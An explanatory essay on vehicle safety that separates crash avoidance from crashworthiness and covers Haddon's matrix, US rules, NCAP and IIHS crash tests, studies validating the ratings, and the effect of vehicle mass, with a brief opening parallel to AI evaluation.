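# Crashworthiness and crash avoidance as separate dimensions of vehicle safety, and the parallel in AI evaluation

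## Whether a car crashes and what happens when it does

Vehicle safety, the part of road safety that depends on how manufacturers design and equip the vehicle, has two components. Crash avoidance is how well a vehicle, with its driver, prevents crashes or reduces their speed. Brakes, lamps and tyres contribute to it, as does electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to keep a car on the path its driver steers. Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects people from injury in a crash. Seat belts, airbags and a passenger compartment that keeps its shape contribute to it.

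A car can be good at avoiding crashes but poor at protecting its occupants, or the reverse. An old sports car with superb brakes and no airbags might rarely crash but injure its occupants badly when it does, while a sluggish modern saloon might crash more often but leave most of its occupants unhurt. If the two cars have the same injury rate, that figure alone doesn't show which one avoids crashes and which one protects people in them. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar problem. A system may cause little harm because it is competent enough to fail rarely, and evaluators can then learn little from its record about the damage it would do if it failed or attempted something harmful. The problem is much older for cars, and there are crash tests, court rulings and decades of road data on it.

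Engineers also call crash avoidance primary or active safety, and crashworthiness secondary or passive safety. A fact sheet from NRSPP, an Australian road safety partnership, treats "active safety" and "passive safety" as synonyms for crash avoidance and crashworthiness, but others use the words differently. The European Commission, in *Vehicle Safety 2018* (2018), advises care with "active safety" because it can also mean devices that deploy to protect people, such as a bonnet that pops up under a pedestrian. William Haddon, a physician and the first director of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that writes US vehicle rules, used the words in another way from the early 1960s. He called a measure active if people must do something for it to work, and passive if it works without them (*Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*,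 1980). By his definition, a seat belt that the driver has to buckle is active and ESC is passive, while engineers classify them the other way round.

US law uses the less ambiguous pair of terms, crashworthiness and crash avoidance. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for vehicle consumer information (2018) defines crashworthiness as the protection a passenger vehicle gives its own passengers against injury or death in an accident, and crash avoidance as "preventing or mitigating a crash". The crashworthiness definition dates from a 1972 statute, but Congress added the one for crash avoidance only in 2012, according to the code's amendment note. The word "mitigating" blurs the line between the two a little, because a car that brakes hard and still hits something has mitigated a crash without preventing it, and the people inside benefit in much the way they would from a better airbag.

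### From survivable falls to the second collision

For a long time, injury researchers mostly looked for the failings of whoever caused the accident. Hugh DeHaven did more than anyone to change that. In 1917, when he was a trainee pilot, another trainee hit his aeroplane over Texas. He fell 500 feet and survived with two broken legs and a ruptured pancreas. Other pilots put his survival down to luck, but DeHaven thought there were physical reasons for it and began to match pilots' head injuries to the hard parts of their cockpits, as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader recounts in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*.

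DeHaven then collected cases of people who had survived long falls. One man fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and was back at work after a day in hospital, although DeHaven estimated the force of the landing at just under 25,000 pounds. DeHaven published an analysis of such falls in the journal *War Medicine* in 1942.

The explanation is stopping distance. If a body moving at speed v comes to rest evenly over a distance d, its deceleration is

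a = v² / 2d

so doubling the distance halves the load. DeHaven liked to say that a head striking a surface at 50 mph, if the surface gives by five or six inches, suffers less force than the head of someone who slips and hits ice. That sounds wrong, but the formula bears it out. Stopping from 50 mph in five inches takes about 200 times the force of gravity, and in six inches about 170. DeHaven put the speed of a head in a simple fall at roughly 15 mph, and at that speed the load passes 200 times gravity once the give is less than half an inch. Ice gives hardly at all. Two hundred times gravity is also about what DeHaven thought a human body could bear for an instant, when the force acts across its long axis.

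Speed alone does not determine whether someone gets hurt. Cornell University's medical college made DeHaven a research associate, and groups there, at UCLA and at Holloman Air Force Base confirmed and extended his findings. By the 1950s Cornell's researchers were working on car safety, and they pointed to door latches that held, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering wheels and seat belts.

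All of these deal with what safety engineers call the second collision, when the occupant hits the inside of the car. In the first collision, the car hits something and its front crumples. An unrestrained occupant keeps moving at the car's pre-crash speed until they hit the steering wheel, windscreen or dashboard.

Suppose a car hits a wall at 50 km/h and its front crushes by 60 cm. The cabin decelerates at an average of about 16 times gravity, and a belted driver slows with it over most of that distance. An unbelted driver in the same crash keeps moving at nearly 50 km/h until they hit the dashboard, which has almost stopped by then. They then have to stop within the distance that the dashboard and their body compress. If that distance is 5 cm, they decelerate at an average of close to 200 times gravity.

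In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written around the end of 1967, Haddon estimated how often people would be hurt over the life of a car, rather than on a single trip. In at least one American car in five, someone would at some point be injured by violent impact with the interior, and about one vehicle in thirty would hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill. He was answering the objection that crashes were too rare for manufacturers to design around. His figures are rough, since he combined a national health survey with assumptions about how long cars last, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the objection to hold. Haddon still thought crash prevention was important, but too narrow to be the whole safety effort.

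Haddon was also optimistic about what better interiors could do. For decades, carmakers had built steering shafts that he likened to a spear aimed at the driver's chest. Three of the four big American companies introduced energy-absorbing replacements in the autumn of 1966, and he cited an estimate that these were cutting driver deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 per cent. The estimate came from preliminary research on equipment barely a year old, so it is better evidence of the optimism of the time than of how well the new shafts worked.

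Nader brought the argument to the public in 1965 with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a critique of the motor industry. He had read DeHaven's falls paper as a first-year law student in the mid-1950s. Wikipedia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* places the book at the peak of the public pressure that preceded the federal safety laws of 1966. Nader later argued in his column on DeHaven that Cornell had shown how to make crashes survivable with a tiny government budget, while companies worth billions put their effort into styling. If he is right, many road deaths result from a design decision, whoever was at fault for the crash. Nader took part in these events and his account favors his own side, but Haddon, writing as an official and later as head of an insurers' institute, told much the same story about DeHaven.

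The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which took effect on 9 September of that year, defines "motor vehicle safety" in two parts. Vehicles must perform in a way that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and also against unreasonable risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". Congress made the same distinction in the section on research, telling the government to collect data on how vehicle characteristics relate to accidents, and separately on how they relate to the resulting deaths and injuries. Both parts of the definition are still in the U.S. Code.

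### Haddon's matrix

Haddon's best-known contribution was the Haddon matrix, a nine-cell grid for sorting the factors that bear on a crash. It crosses three phases (before, during and after the crash) with three kinds of factor (the person, the vehicle and the environment). Haddon often split the environment into physical and social parts.

The matrix was partly a reaction against talk of "the cause" of a crash. Science Serving Society's *Environment, roadway, and vehicle*, which dates the matrix to 1972, lists factors that might have contributed to a single death, including a bald tyre, a young driver, rain and an unfastened belt. If any of these had been different, the person might have lived, so singling out one as the cause does little to help prevent deaths.

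In an invented example, a tired 75-year-old man driving home on a wet country road drifts wide at a bend and hits a lighting pole at 50 km/h. The row for the crash phase might look like this.

| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the crash | He wears a lap and shoulder belt, but at his age the load from it may break ribs | The front crushes, the steering column collapses and the door latches hold | The pole is rigid; one with a breakaway base would have let the car through more gently |

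The driver's tiredness, the state of his tyres and the shape of the bend belong in the pre-crash row, and the speed of the ambulance belongs in the post-crash row. Crash avoidance is the vehicle cell of the pre-crash row, and crashworthiness is mostly the vehicle cell of the crash row. Factors in the neighbouring cells can also change the outcome. For example, any car looks less crashworthy when it hits a rigid pole.

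Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* puts the choice to wear a seat belt in the pre-crash row, because people make that choice before they set off. The European Commission puts belt use in the crash row, because that is when a belt protects people. Either placement is defensible for brainstorming, but only the Commission's separates avoidance from protection, since a belt doesn't prevent crashes. If safety measures were sorted by when they were chosen or installed, almost all crash protection would count as avoidance, because the factory fits it before any crash.

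Haddon saw the phases as options and did not assume that the earliest was the best place to act. He used polio as a comparison. A town could close its swimming pools to keep children away from the virus, or it could vaccinate them, which works later in the chain and does not require children to change their behavior permanently. He added that the matrix is an aid to thinking and cannot determine which measure to choose, since that requires quantitative information.

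### Injuries as a product of three factors

The simplest way to put quantities on the split is an identity:

injuries = exposure × (crashes ÷ exposure) × (injuries ÷ crashes)

Exposure is the amount of driving in which a crash could happen, usually measured in kilometres or vehicle-years. The crash involvement rate is the number of crashes per unit of exposure. Injuries per crash depends on how many people are in the crash and on the injury risk given a crash, which is the share of those people who are injured or killed. Multiplying exposure, the crash involvement rate and injuries per crash gives the total number of injuries. This identity holds for any set of crashes because exposure and crashes cancel.

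Here are two invented cars, each carrying only a driver.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 100 million km | 100 million km |
| Crashes per million km | 1 | 4 |
| Crashes | 100 | 400 |
| Injuries per 100 crashes | 20 | 5 |
| Injuries | 20 | 20 |

Cars A and B pose the same risk to their drivers per kilometre, but Car A limits that risk by crashing rarely and Car B by protecting its driver well in a crash.

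The difference between the cars matters to a driver who is sitting at a red light when a lorry fails to stop. Car A's ability to avoid crashes is of little use then, and if this crash is like the others in the table, its driver is four times as likely to be injured as the driver of Car B. An insurer that pays for bodywork would rather cover Car A, which needs a quarter as many repairs. An engineer can see from the table that if Car B kept its protection but crashed as rarely as Car A, its injuries would fall from 20 to 5.

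Because the crash rate and the number of injuries per crash multiply, cutting the first by 30 per cent and the second by 40 per cent leaves 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the injuries. This is a reduction of 58 per cent, not the 70 per cent given by adding the two cuts.

For one of the factors, NRSPP cites estimates from the Monash University Accident Research Centre of how often a driver dies or goes to hospital once involved in a crash that injured someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. The figure was 6.0 drivers per 100 crash involvements for cars built between 1964 and 1973, and 2.2 for cars built between 2003 and 2007. NRSPP describes the newer cars as almost three times safer. That is a fair description of their crashworthiness, but the figures don't measure how often either generation crashed. They also depend on what counts as a crash. If Monash had included every scrape in a car park, injuries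 per crash would have been far lower and the crash rate far higher, even though the same number of people would have gone to hospital.

The identity is always true, but injuries per crash depends on which crashes the car has as well as on its structure. For example, if a model has 100 crashes, of which 80 are mild with a 5 per cent chance of injury and 20 are severe with a 50 per cent chance, we would expect 14 injuries. If a new device prevents 60 of the mild crashes and none of the severe ones, we would expect 11 injuries from the remaining 40 crashes. The car has become safer with no change to its structure, yet injuries per crash have risen from 0.14 to about 0.28. An analyst who attributed that rise to the structure would wrongly report that the car now protects its driver half as well. Researchers who estimate these factors from road data have to deal with this problem constantly.

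### How US rules follow the split, and what belongs to both sides

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding US rules for new vehicles, have numbers that roughly follow Haddon's phases. In NHTSA's *Quick Reference Guide (2010 Version) to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2011) the list falls into three blocks:

- **100 series, before the crash.** No. 108 covers lamps, No. 111 mirrors, No. 126 ESC, No. 135 the brakes of light vehicles and No. 138 tyre pressure monitoring.
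- **200 series, during the crash.** No. 203 deals with the driver's impact against the steering control, No. 206 with door locks, No. 208 with occupant protection in general and No. 214 with side impacts.
- **300 series, after the crash.** No. 301 concerns fuel leaks, No. 302 the flammability of interior materials and No. 305 electrolyte spillage and electric shock in electric vehicles.

The first standard to take effect was a crashworthiness rule, No. 209 on seat belts, on 1 March 1967.

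The numbering doesn't match the phases exactly. No. 118 is in the avoidance block, but it is meant to stop power windows from injuring people, a hazard that involves no road crash. No. 217 is among the crashworthiness rules, but it deals partly with emergency exits on buses, which passengers need mainly after the bus has come to rest. A few later numbers, such as No. 401 on releases inside car boots, don't correspond to any phase.

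Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when sensors predict a collision, can't be assigned to a single category because it can either prevent a crash or make one less severe. Suppose a car with AEB approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h and can slow by 7 metres per second every second. It needs just under 20 metres to stop. If the brakes come on 20 metres away, the car stops just short of the vehicle. If they come on 15 metres away, it hits at about 30 km/h, with roughly a quarter of its original energy. In the statistics, the first outcome lowers the crash involvement rate, while the second leaves the crash count unchanged and lowers injuries per crash, so the same device appears to improve crash avoidance in one case and crashworthiness in the other.

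The European Commission has a separate category, crash mitigation, for systems that act before a crash to make it less severe. Lower speed in ordinary driving also makes crashes both rarer and less severe. By the rule of thumb the Commission quotes, a 1 per cent fall in average speed goes with 2 per cent fewer injury crashes and 4 per cent fewer fatal ones. Because fatal crashes fall faster than injury crashes, the crashes that remain are less severe on average. Systems that hold a car to the speed limit therefore belong in both categories, and the Commission's table of safety measures lists them twice, as "intelligent speed adaptation" under crash avoidance and as "intelligent speed assistance" under mitigation.

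## How a laboratory crash measures protection without measuring driving

On the road, the number of injuries per crash depends partly on which crashes a car has. In a laboratory, engineers can give every car the same crash by choosing the speed, the angle and the object it hits. Since every car in the test crashes exactly once, the result reflects only the injury risk in that crash, not the crash involvement rate.

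NHTSA has run a frontal test of this kind since model year 1979 as part of its New Car Assessment Program (US NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers.

### Towing a car into a wall

NHTSA pays outside laboratories to run its crash tests and gives them detailed instructions. Its *Laboratory Test Procedure for New Car Assessment Program Frontal Impact Testing* (2012) requires technicians to drain the fuel, run the engine until it stops, and refill the tank with a purple solvent so that any leak will show up on film. They then put the gearbox in neutral, release the parking brake, and leave the ignition on so that the airbags will work.

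A cable then tows the car along a straight track at least 500 feet long. The car reaches full speed in roughly the first 100 feet. Its acceleration is limited to half that of gravity because a harder pull would shift the dummies in their seats. The remaining distance lets the dummies and the speed settle. A guide rail keeps the car straight. Near the end the cable releases the car, which rolls freely into the wall at 56.3 km/h (35 mph), give or take 0.8 km/h. A car at the top of that range carries about 6 per cent more energy than one at the bottom. A laboratory that misses the range normally has to buy another car and repeat the test at its own expense.

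The wall is a block of reinforced concrete weighing about 100,000 pounds, and load cells on its face measure the force of the impact. When a contractor crashed a 2023 Hyundai Santa Cruz for NHTSA at the same 56.3 km/h, the wall had 176 load cells. Because the wall doesn't move, the car's delta-v (its change in velocity during the impact) is its impact speed plus its small rebound speed.

How well the car drives doesn't affect the test result. The gearbox is in neutral, so engine power can't affect the speed. The rail steers the car, so handling and driver skill don't matter either. A car that braked itself would spoil the test, since NHTSA requires a constant speed over the last five feet. The engine does affect how the front crushes, but only because it is a heavy object behind the bumper, whether or not it runs.

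### From a dummy's head to a star rating

The driver's seat holds a dummy the size of an average man. The dummy in the front passenger seat is the size of a 5th-percentile woman, so only about one woman in twenty is smaller. Sensors record the acceleration of the head and chest, how far the chest compresses, the forces and bending in the neck, and the load along each thigh bone. Technicians measure the dummies' positions to within 3 mm. They also coat the face and knees with colored chalk and paint the car's interior white, so a red smudge on the dashboard shows where the driver's left knee hit it.

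Engineers then have to turn these readings into something that says how badly a person would have been hurt. For the head, the usual measure is the head injury criterion (HIC):

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the head at time t, in multiples of gravity (g), and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, in seconds. The part in square brackets is the average acceleration between those two moments. A computer raises that average to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the interval. It repeats this for every interval up to a set maximum, usually 15 or 36 milliseconds, and the largest value is the HIC.

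The exponent makes a short, hard blow count for more than a longer, gentler one. Suppose a head slows by about 32 km/h at a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds. The HIC is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 420. If a harder dashboard slows the head by the same amount in half the time, at 120 g, the HIC is about 1,180, almost three times as high. HIC thus lets a laboratory calculate the effect of stopping distance that DeHaven described.

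FMVSS No. 208, the US rule on occupant protection, limits the head injury criterion (HIC) to 1,000 for intervals of up to 36 milliseconds and 700 for intervals of up to 15, according to UBC Wiki. A HIC of 700 has no obvious meaning to a car buyer, so researchers convert such values into probabilities of injury by fitting curves to experiments in which both the load and the injury are known. For an average-sized man, 700 on the 15-millisecond version corresponds to about a 5 per cent risk of severe injury, according to an estimate cited in *Guidelines for Rating Injury Measures* (2008) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

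These curves are usually S-shaped. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b × HIC))

where p is the probability of injury and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. With a = 5 and b = 0.003, which are round numbers chosen here so that the curve passes close to 5 per cent at 700, the risk is about 12 per cent at 1,000, 38 per cent at 1,500 and 73 per cent at 2,000. Cutting the HIC from 1,500 to 1,000 would therefore do a driver far more good than cutting it from 700 to 200, even though the reduction is the same size.

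The chest, neck and legs have their own curves. Suppose a dummy's readings imply a 5 per cent risk of serious injury to the head, 8 per cent to the chest, 3 per cent to the neck and 2 per cent to the legs. If we treat these risks as independent, the chance of escaping all four injuries is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one. In the current US system, which dates from model year 2011, NHTSA expresses the risk relative to a fixed baseline and converts the result into one to five stars. The boundaries between stars are sharp, so a car can gain or lose one on a small difference. Even rounding can affect the rating, and NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2014) is a formal correction about how the agency rounds a final 5.

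### Adding other kinds of crash

A crash into a full-width wall loads both sides of a car's front at once. The front is stiff under that load, so the cabin slows abruptly, which puts heavy demands on the belts and airbags. When a crash involves only part of the front, less of the structure absorbs the energy, and the main danger is that the cabin collapses around the driver. IIHS built its program largely around these partial-front crashes. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) gives the original test set-ups, which appear below beside the US NCAP frontal test.

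| Test | First used | Set-up | Main thing it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NCAP frontal | 1979 | Whole front hits a rigid wall at 35 mph | How well belts and airbags cope with abrupt deceleration |
| IIHS moderate overlap | 1995 | 40 per cent of the front hits a barrier at 40 mph | Whether one side of the front can keep the cabin intact |
| IIHS side | 2003 | A 3,300-pound block shaped like an SUV's front hits the driver's side at 31 mph | Protection where there is little to crush between the person and the other vehicle |
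| IIHS roof strength | 2009 | A metal plate pushes the roof down by 5 inches | Whether the roof would hold in a rollover |
| IIHS small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 25 per cent of the front hits a barrier at 40 mph | Protection when the crash misses most of the main front structure |

IIHS has since made some of these tests harder. In the newer side test, a heavier block hits the car at a higher speed, and the newer moderate overlap test has a second dummy in the back seat.

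US NCAP has also added two side tests, one with a moving barrier and one with a pole, and a rollover rating, but its frontal test still uses a flat wall. When NHTSA reviewed the program in 2007, Consumers Union and the consumer group Public Citizen wanted it to add an offset crash, which Public Citizen thought would provide far more information about a car's structure. Toyota also encouraged the agency to look into it. Most manufacturers that commented on the issue supported keeping the existing test, and NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) kept it, with new dummies and injury criteria. As a result, the two American programs complement each other, and a car can do well in one and badly in the other.

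None of these frontal tests shows how a small car would fare against a large one, because a car that hits a fixed barrier has to absorb only its own kinetic energy. The tests also don't measure the risk to people in whatever the car hits.

### Whether good scores go with survival

A low HIC in a laboratory matters only if drivers of such cars survive more often on the road. In an appropriations act for 1992, Congress told NHTSA to find out whether they do. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, explained why simply comparing death rates for cars with good and bad scores doesn't work. Among cars from model years 1985 to 1987, the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths per million registered vehicles a year and the Corvette had 520. Kahane thought it very unlikely that one model was intrinsically nine times as dangerous as another, and attributed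 the difference mainly to the drivers. Even after adjustment for the drivers' age and sex and the size of the car, the Chevrolet Nova's death rate was 36 per cent higher than that of the four-door Toyota Corolla, which was essentially the same car.

He got around this by looking only at head-on collisions between two cars. Once the cars collide, which driver dies depends on how well each car protects its driver, how much each car weighs, and how frail each driver is. One driver may have been sober and careful and the other drunk and on the wrong side of the road, but that has almost no influence on which of them dies.

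Kahane found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars closely matched models that NHTSA had tested. From the weights of the cars and the age and sex of the drivers, he calculated how many deaths to expect on each side. In 125 of the collisions, one car's model had recorded more than 56 g in the dummy's chest and the other's had recorded 56 g or less. He expected 68.2 deaths in the cars with the worse scores, but 80 drivers died. In the cars with the better scores he expected 77.6 deaths, and 74 drivers died. The reduction in risk for the better cars is

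1 − (74 ÷ 80) / (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 0.19

or 19 per cent. Dividing the cars by HIC alone gave a reduction of 14 per cent. The largest of the main results, 26 per cent, came from a composite of the injury probabilities for the head, chest and legs:

composite = 0.21 × head + 2.7 × chest + 1.5 × (left thigh + right thigh)

The 26 per cent is probably slightly too high, because Kahane chose the weights to fit the same collisions he used to measure the effect. On a stricter set of 310 collisions, the composite was only slightly better than an unweighted sum. He also picked the 56 g boundary because it gave the biggest difference in a sample of about that size. Still, every way of dividing the cars that NHTSA tried gave a statistically significant result in the same direction, so these choices are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

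Thigh loads alone predicted a 20 per cent difference in deaths, even though leg injuries by themselves seldom kill anyone. Kahane didn't fully understand why, but he pointed out that well-designed cars tend to do well on all the measurements. A low thigh load may therefore be more a sign of a good car than a cause of survival. It can still help a buyer identify the safer car, but it would be misleading if a manufacturer padded the underside of the dashboard and changed nothing else.

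Kahane also found no significant difference in fatality risk between cars with exceptionally good scores and those with average ones, so the scores could be used to identify the bad cars but not to rank the rest.

The IIHS ratings have similar support, with wider margins of error. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* compared drivers in fatal crashes between two vehicles of similar type, one rated good and the other poor in the moderate overlap test. In head-on crashes, the odds of death were about 74 per cent lower in the good vehicle, with confidence limits of 28 and 91 per cent. In two-vehicle crashes of all kinds, the odds were 34 per cent lower, which wasn't statistically significant. We expect the effect to shrink as crashes become less like the test, but the limits are too wide to show by how much.

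European researchers have done similar work on Euro NCAP, the European counterpart of US NCAP. Tingvall (2002) found that, in collisions between cars, those with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than those with two stars or no rating, counting severe and fatal injuries, but found no significant difference for minor injuries. *Paired Comparison Study*, a German analysis of frontal collisions, put the chance that the driver of a high-rated car is less injured than the driver of a low-rated one at about 70 per cent. That means odds of a little over two to one, not 70 per cent fewer injuries. The Swedish insurer Folksam rates car models by deaths and lasting injuries in real crashes, and its ratings also correlate with Euro NCAP's scores.

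All of these comparisons are between different models, so some unmeasured difference between models could still explain the results. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk*, Harless and Hoffer (2007) instead studied vehicle lines that NHTSA or IIHS had tested more than once, and asked whether fewer drivers died in the versions with better ratings. Each line probably attracts similar buyers from one version to the next, so differences in driver behavior should roughly cancel out.

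Harless and Hoffer found large and statistically significant differences in fatality risk between passenger car versions that NHTSA rated one to four stars and those it rated five. The IIHS ratings also predicted fatality risk in cars, though in a smaller sample. Neither program's ratings predicted it in trucks. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), trucks with the worst possible rating had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best.

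This method also has a weakness, because a redesign that improves a rating may change the vehicle's weight or attract different buyers. The head-on studies avoid that weakness, or at least reduce it, and they agree with Harless and Hoffer about cars. Truck buyers in 2007 had little reason to rely on the star ratings, because there was no such agreement about trucks. Kahane had left trucks out for lack of data, and Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS result because so few truck lines had repeat tests.

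### Crashes and people outside the test

Only a tiny share of real crashes look like a US NCAP test. Public Citizen criticized the test's speed, arguing from 2003 data that fatal head-on crashes happen disproportionately at speeds above 35 mph. But those were travel speeds, and drivers often brake before impact. Delta-v, the change in velocity during a crash, is a fairer comparison, and Kahane wrote that the test's delta-v was close to the average in fatal frontal crashes. The test is therefore less gentle than the travel speeds suggest, though many deaths occur in crashes more severe than the average.

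The shape of the impact is a bigger problem. A team at NHTSA reviewed every case in a national sample of crashes up to 2007 in which a belted driver or front passenger of a vehicle from model year 2000 or later had died in a frontal crash. Some of the crashes were too violent for anyone to survive. In many of the others, the car's main front structure had hardly engaged with whatever it hit, because the car struck a narrow object or caught another vehicle with one corner. A test with a flat wall can't reproduce those impacts. IIHS had asked NHTSA in 2007 to add a frontal crash into a pole, but General Motors had replied that the gains would be limited and the money would do more good elsewhere. The review's findings support IIHS's request, and IIHS introduced its own small overlap test in 2012.

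The dummies also represent only a narrow range of people. By Kahane's formulas, a belted 50-year-old woman in a 2,500-pound car is 10.8 times as likely to die in a fatal head-on collision with a 3,000-pound car as the belted 20-year-old man driving it. Part of that difference comes from the cars' weights and part from age and sex, but the frontal test has no dummy that represents an older person. HIC is also calculated only from straight-line acceleration, so it ignores rotation, which can injure the head too. NHTSA set out plans for newer dummies and new risk curves in the Federal Register (2015), but in 2020 its frontal tests still used the older Hybrid III dummies.

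### Designing to the test

Manufacturers know exactly what the test will be, and they build cars to pass it. US NCAP crashes cars at 35 mph, while the binding federal test at the time used 30 mph, so the NCAP crash involves 36 per cent more energy. In 1979, fewer than a quarter of cars met the federal injury limits at the higher speed. By model years 1986 to 1991, more than 60 per cent did, and Kahane remarked that manufacturers were "designing their vehicles to 35 mph".

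That is partly what NHTSA wanted. Belted drivers were 24 per cent less likely to die in real head-on collisions in cars from 1987–91 than in cars from 1979–82, so the improvement wasn't confined to the laboratory. Kahane did not give US NCAP all the credit, because a new federal requirement for automatic protection, such as airbags, was also pushing manufacturers to protect occupants better.

Once nearly every car does well, though, the ratings stop being useful. NHTSA calculated that fewer than 30 per cent of the vehicles it tested for model year 1979 would have earned four or five stars for the driver, compared with 98 per cent for 2007. GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, had already complained that buyers could see few differences among new vehicles and that manufacturers had little incentive to improve them further. The new criteria for model year 2011 were partly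 meant to spread the scores out again.

A less welcome kind of designing to the test emerged with the small overlap crash. IIHS at first ran it only on the driver's side, and some manufacturers strengthened only that side of their cars. A manufacturer trying to make small overlap crashes survivable would have had no reason to leave the other side weaker. The front passenger in these cars had less protection than the driver, and buyers couldn't have known this from the rating. IIHS discovered the difference by running the same crash on the passenger side, and it then began to rate passenger-side protection as well.

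## Vehicle mass and why crash ratings compare only similar cars

When two cars collide, each car's weight partly determines what happens to the people inside, so Kahane had to allow for weight in his study of head-on collisions.

### Delta-v in a head-on crash

Suppose Car 1 and Car 2, with masses m₁ and m₂, drive straight at each other at speeds v₁ and v₂ and lock together on impact. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the crash doesn't change the total. If we count Car 1's direction as positive, the joined wreck moves off at

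V = (m₁v₁ − m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Car 1 has gone from v₁ to V, so its delta-v is

Δv₁ = v₁ − V = (v₁ + v₂) × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

In words, a car's delta-v is the closing speed multiplied by the other car's share of the total mass.

When a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg car collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h, they push on each other with equal force, so the lighter car decelerates twice as hard. The closing speed is 100 km/h. If the cars stay together, the lighter car's change in velocity (delta-v) is 100 × 2,400 / 3,600, or about 67 km/h, and the heavier car's is about 33 km/h. The wreck moves at about 17 km/h in the heavier car's direction, so the lighter car's driver goes from 50 km/h forwards to 17 km/h backwards. If the cars bounce apart a little, both delta-v figures rise in the same proportion.

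If each of these cars instead hits a rigid wall at 50 km/h in a crash test, its delta-v is about 50 km/h, and both cars might get the same star rating. In the collision with each other, the light car's delta-v is a third higher than in the test and the heavy car's is a third lower.

IIHS showed the effect in 2019 by crashing a small Kia into a midsize Kia SUV and a Toyota minicar into a large Toyota. Both small cars had good ratings in all five IIHS tests relevant to driver protection. Both did poorly against the larger vehicles, according to *Vehicle size and weight*, a summary by IIHS statistician Monfort.

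### The rules for comparing ratings

Rating bodies tell buyers which comparisons to avoid. NHTSA allows comparisons of frontal ratings only between vehicles "in the same class and whose weight is plus or minus 250 pounds". The same limit applies to the overall star rating, because it includes the frontal result. A buyer may compare a 3,400-pound car with a 3,650-pound car, but not a 3,600-pound pickup with a 3,400-pound van, because their classes differ. The weight limit applies to each pair of vehicles, so the 3,650-pound car can also be compared with a 3,900-pound car, but the 3,400-pound car can't be.

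IIHS's *About our tests* says that frontal results "can't be used to compare vehicle performance across weight classes", but gives no figure in pounds. It adds that the heavier of two vehicles with equal frontal ratings usually protects people better in real crashes. The reason it gives is kinetic energy. At 50 km/h, a 2,400 kg car brings about 231 kilojoules to the barrier and a 1,200 kg car about 116, so the heavy car's front has more energy to absorb. In that sense the test is more severe for the heavy car, even though that car is the safer one to be in if the two collide.

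Euro NCAP tells buyers that "only those vehicles of similar size and mass can be compared", but doesn't give a number for how similar they must be. It groups cars into classes such as superminis, large family cars and small SUVs, but these are only a loose guide to mass. Ellway, van Ratingen and colleagues point out in *Euro NCAP Mobile Progressive Deformable Barrier Testing* that manufacturers declare the category themselves and that the categories aren't clearly defined. Euro NCAP hasn't always kept its own awards within classes. Its *Best in class cars* describes a "Best Performer" prize for the highest weighted score in any class.

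Since 2020, Euro NCAP's offset frontal test has crashed the car into an oncoming trolley, with both travelling at 50 km/h. The trolley weighs 1,400 kg, according to Sandner, an engineer at the German motoring club ADAC who helped develop the test. By the momentum formula, the 1,200 kg car would have a delta-v of about 54 km/h and the 2,400 kg car about 37 km/h. Unlike a wall, the trolley gives a heavy car some of the advantage it would have on the road, so a good result may reflect its weight as well as its design.

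However, NHTSA and IIHS both let buyers compare side ratings across all weights, because the same barrier hits every vehicle. The result therefore includes any advantage a heavy vehicle has in being harder to push sideways. In the current IIHS test, a 4,200-pound barrier strikes at 37 mph. If the barrier and vehicle moved together after the impact, a 3,000-pound car would change speed by about 22 mph and a 5,000-pound SUV by about 17 mph.

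### From delta-v to deaths

Leonard Evans, a safety researcher who worked for many years at General Motors, measured how strongly mass affects who dies. Evans (2001), in *Causal influence of car mass and size on driver fatality risk*, gives the relationship for head-on crashes between two cars as

R = μ^3.58

where μ is the mass of the heavier car divided by that of the lighter, and R is the lighter car's driver's risk of death divided by the heavier car's driver's. For the 1,200 and 2,400 kg cars, μ is 2 and R is about 12. A much smaller gap matters too. If one car is 20 per cent heavier than the other, which Evans and Gerrish (2001), in *Gender And Age Influence On Fatality Risk From The Same Physical Impact*, call a typical disparity, the driver of the lighter car is about twice as likely to die.

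The momentum formula explains why the law has this shape. The ratio of the two delta-vs is exactly μ, so if the chance of dying rises as some power of delta-v, the ratio of the two chances rises as the same power of μ. Evans (1993), in *Driver injury and fatality risk in two-car crashes versus mass ratio*, checked this by combining the momentum formula with the risk of death at each delta-v in a national sample of crashes. The result had the same form as the relationship in the death records, which makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to differences between the people who buy light and heavy cars.

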